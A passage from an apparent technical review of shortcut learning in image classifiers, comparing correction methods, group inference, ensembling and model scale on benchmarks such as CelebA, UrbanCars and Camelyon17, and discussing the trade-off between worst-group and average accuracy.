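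| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
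| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
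| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy on six of the nine data sets, but the comparison was uneven. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a second network trained on balanced data, which evaluated four altered versions of every training and validation image. This gave CFKD far more information about the right answer than eight labelled minority images provide. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD.

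The design put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. Both started from a network that, in most cases, had already memorised the minority images, so the loss on those images was close to zero and left little error to correct. DFR normally uses images the network has not seen, but here it reused 32 training images. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified 18% of them, it gained ten points and came second. Its weak results elsewhere are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with an adequate balanced set.

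Choosing the settings proved as difficult as correcting the network. If a candidate correction classifies 30% of a minority group correctly, it has a 9% chance of getting both of the group's validation images right. Among 20 such candidates with independent results, there would be an 85% chance that at least one gets both right. A much better candidate, with 80% accuracy, would get at least one image wrong about a third of the time. On the asymmetric Blond data, P-ClArC was applied at the first layer because of validation accuracy, although layer 6 gave the best test result.

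Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiments without the true group labels. They inferred labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy worked well on Squares but gave no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. On the symmetric Smiling data, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on Follicles, lower than the uncorrected network. On the symmetric Squares data, where the inferred labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC's score rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Since the labels barely changed, this seven-point rise suggests that chance explains many of the smaller differences in the table.

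### Shortcuts that nobody has named

SpRAy also found shortcuts the researchers had not planned. In Camelyon17, it grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in the Blond data, it grouped faces by background colour. Labels for hospital or gender would not have prevented a network from using either shortcut.

Correcting only the named shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. The UrbanCars dataset has two shortcuts, the background and the object beside the car. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which introduced the dataset, found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other. Gradient starvation may explain this. If the background already gives an example a margin of 3, that example has a pull of about 0.05 on the other weights. Once rebalancing removes the background's contribution, the pull returns to 0.5, and the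 model relies more on the object because it is still easier to learn than the car.

A developer could label both features and balance all eight groups, but the number of groups doubles with each additional two-valued feature, and the smallest group shrinks. If two independent shortcuts each match the label 95% of the time, only 1 training image in 400 conflicts with both. Methods that infer groups from errors do not require anyone to name the shortcuts, but a brief first round of training may reveal only the strongest shortcut.

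### Averaging several predictors

D'Amour and colleagues doubt that training several predictors and averaging their outputs solves the problem when a pipeline returns different predictors from different seeds. A rule's influence on the average depends on how often the pipeline returns it and how confident its predictions are, not on whether the application requires it.

Suppose that in version (a) 70% of training runs produce the background rule and 30% the animal rule. With random backgrounds, a predictor chosen at random would have an expected accuracy of 65%. A majority vote over many runs would be more consistent than a single predictor, but it would follow the background every time and score 50%. If the shares were reversed, the vote would score 100%, but the training data would not show which case applies.

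Averaging helps when the predictors make unrelated errors, but not when they all share the same errors, as the ensembles of reward models showed. An ensemble may be more useful as a warning. In the example, the runs would disagree on every cow on sand, and a developer could send those photographs to a person. If every run had learned the background rule, they would all agree and the developer would get no warning.

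### Pretraining and scale

Pretraining could supply the missing combinations, such as cows on beaches, and a larger model might detect the core feature well enough to remove a structural conflict. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text, from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, each model predicted the class whose description best matched the image. The table gives rank correlations across models.

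| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects, but size hardly mattered on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. This result depends somewhat on the wording of the class descriptions. With another set of descriptions, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19, which is small but, with 194 models, unlikely to be due to chance.

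Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average on the worst group of UrbanCars, but the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. This is poor evidence that scale does harm, but better evidence that its effect is unpredictable. In one model family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the models grew, while ImageNet accuracy rose at each step.

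A model can score low here even if it doesn't use a shortcut. Without fine-tuning, it may favour one class description over the other, which lowers accuracy for the other class on every background. The breakdown by group is more informative. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when background and object both matched the car, and at 0.16 when both conflicted with it. For training data size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models thus seem to make better use of context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

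The evidence on data quality is mixed. On UrbanCars, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point difference to curation alone, but DFNDR-2B also uses dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which has the same filtering without reinforcement, averaged 62.8%. Among the sets of 400 million images, the curated MetaCLIP-400M did worse than the loosely filtered LAION-400M (47.5% against 60.3%).

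ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Among models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 86.4%. These models came from different pipelines, so the range does not measure the effect of the random seed. Still, a developer who chose a pretrained model by its ImageNet score would leave its behaviour on mismatched backgrounds largely to chance.

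### The cost in held-out accuracy

Developers may hesitate to add a constraint if it lowers the score by which others judge their model. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a constraint need not lower this score under pure underspecification. If some predictor in F* already satisfies the constraint, then the best predictor that satisfies it has practically the lowest possible risk. In a structural conflict, by contrast, the best predictor on the training distribution uses the spurious feature, so a constraint that forbids this feature must raise the risk on that distribution.

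The three versions of the cow example show both cases. Consider only the photographs where the animal and the background indicate different labels, and let q be the share of these that the predictor labels by the animal.

| Version | Held-out accuracy (%) | Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 100 | 100q |
| (b) | 95 + 5q | 100q |
| (c) | 95 − 5q | 90q |

Raising q does not lower held-out accuracy in version (a), and it improves both scores in version (b). In version (c), it raises accuracy on mismatched backgrounds by 18 points for each point of held-out accuracy lost. The claim is therefore true almost by definition. The open questions are which version a real task resembles and whether training can find the constrained predictor.

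CelebA allows a rough test, because its test images have about the same mix of groups as its training images. Gourabathina and colleagues report 95.0% average and 57.6% worst-group accuracy for standard training. MARLA scored 95.2% and 82.8% without group labels, and 95.2% and 85.0% when tuned with them. The constraint therefore raised worst-group accuracy this far with no visible drop in average accuracy. Blond men are under 1% of the images, so 25 more points on that group can add only about 0.2 points to the average.

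Raising worst-group accuracy further did lower average accuracy. In the SCER paper's results, standard training averaged 95.1%, while SCER averaged 92.7% with 91.4% in the worst group, and Group DRO averaged 91.4% with 89.0% in the worst group. Some photographs may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so that a model can recognise the last few blond men only by calling more dark-haired people blond. The conflict between worst-group and average accuracy would then come from a small part of the data. The methods may also just be inefficient, and a better one might reach 91% in the worst group without lowering the average.

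Waterbirds at first looks more like version (b), because Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there without lowering average accuracy. The pneumonia detectors are closer to version (c). A developer who rejected every correction that lowered the detectors' held-out score would keep the shortcut.
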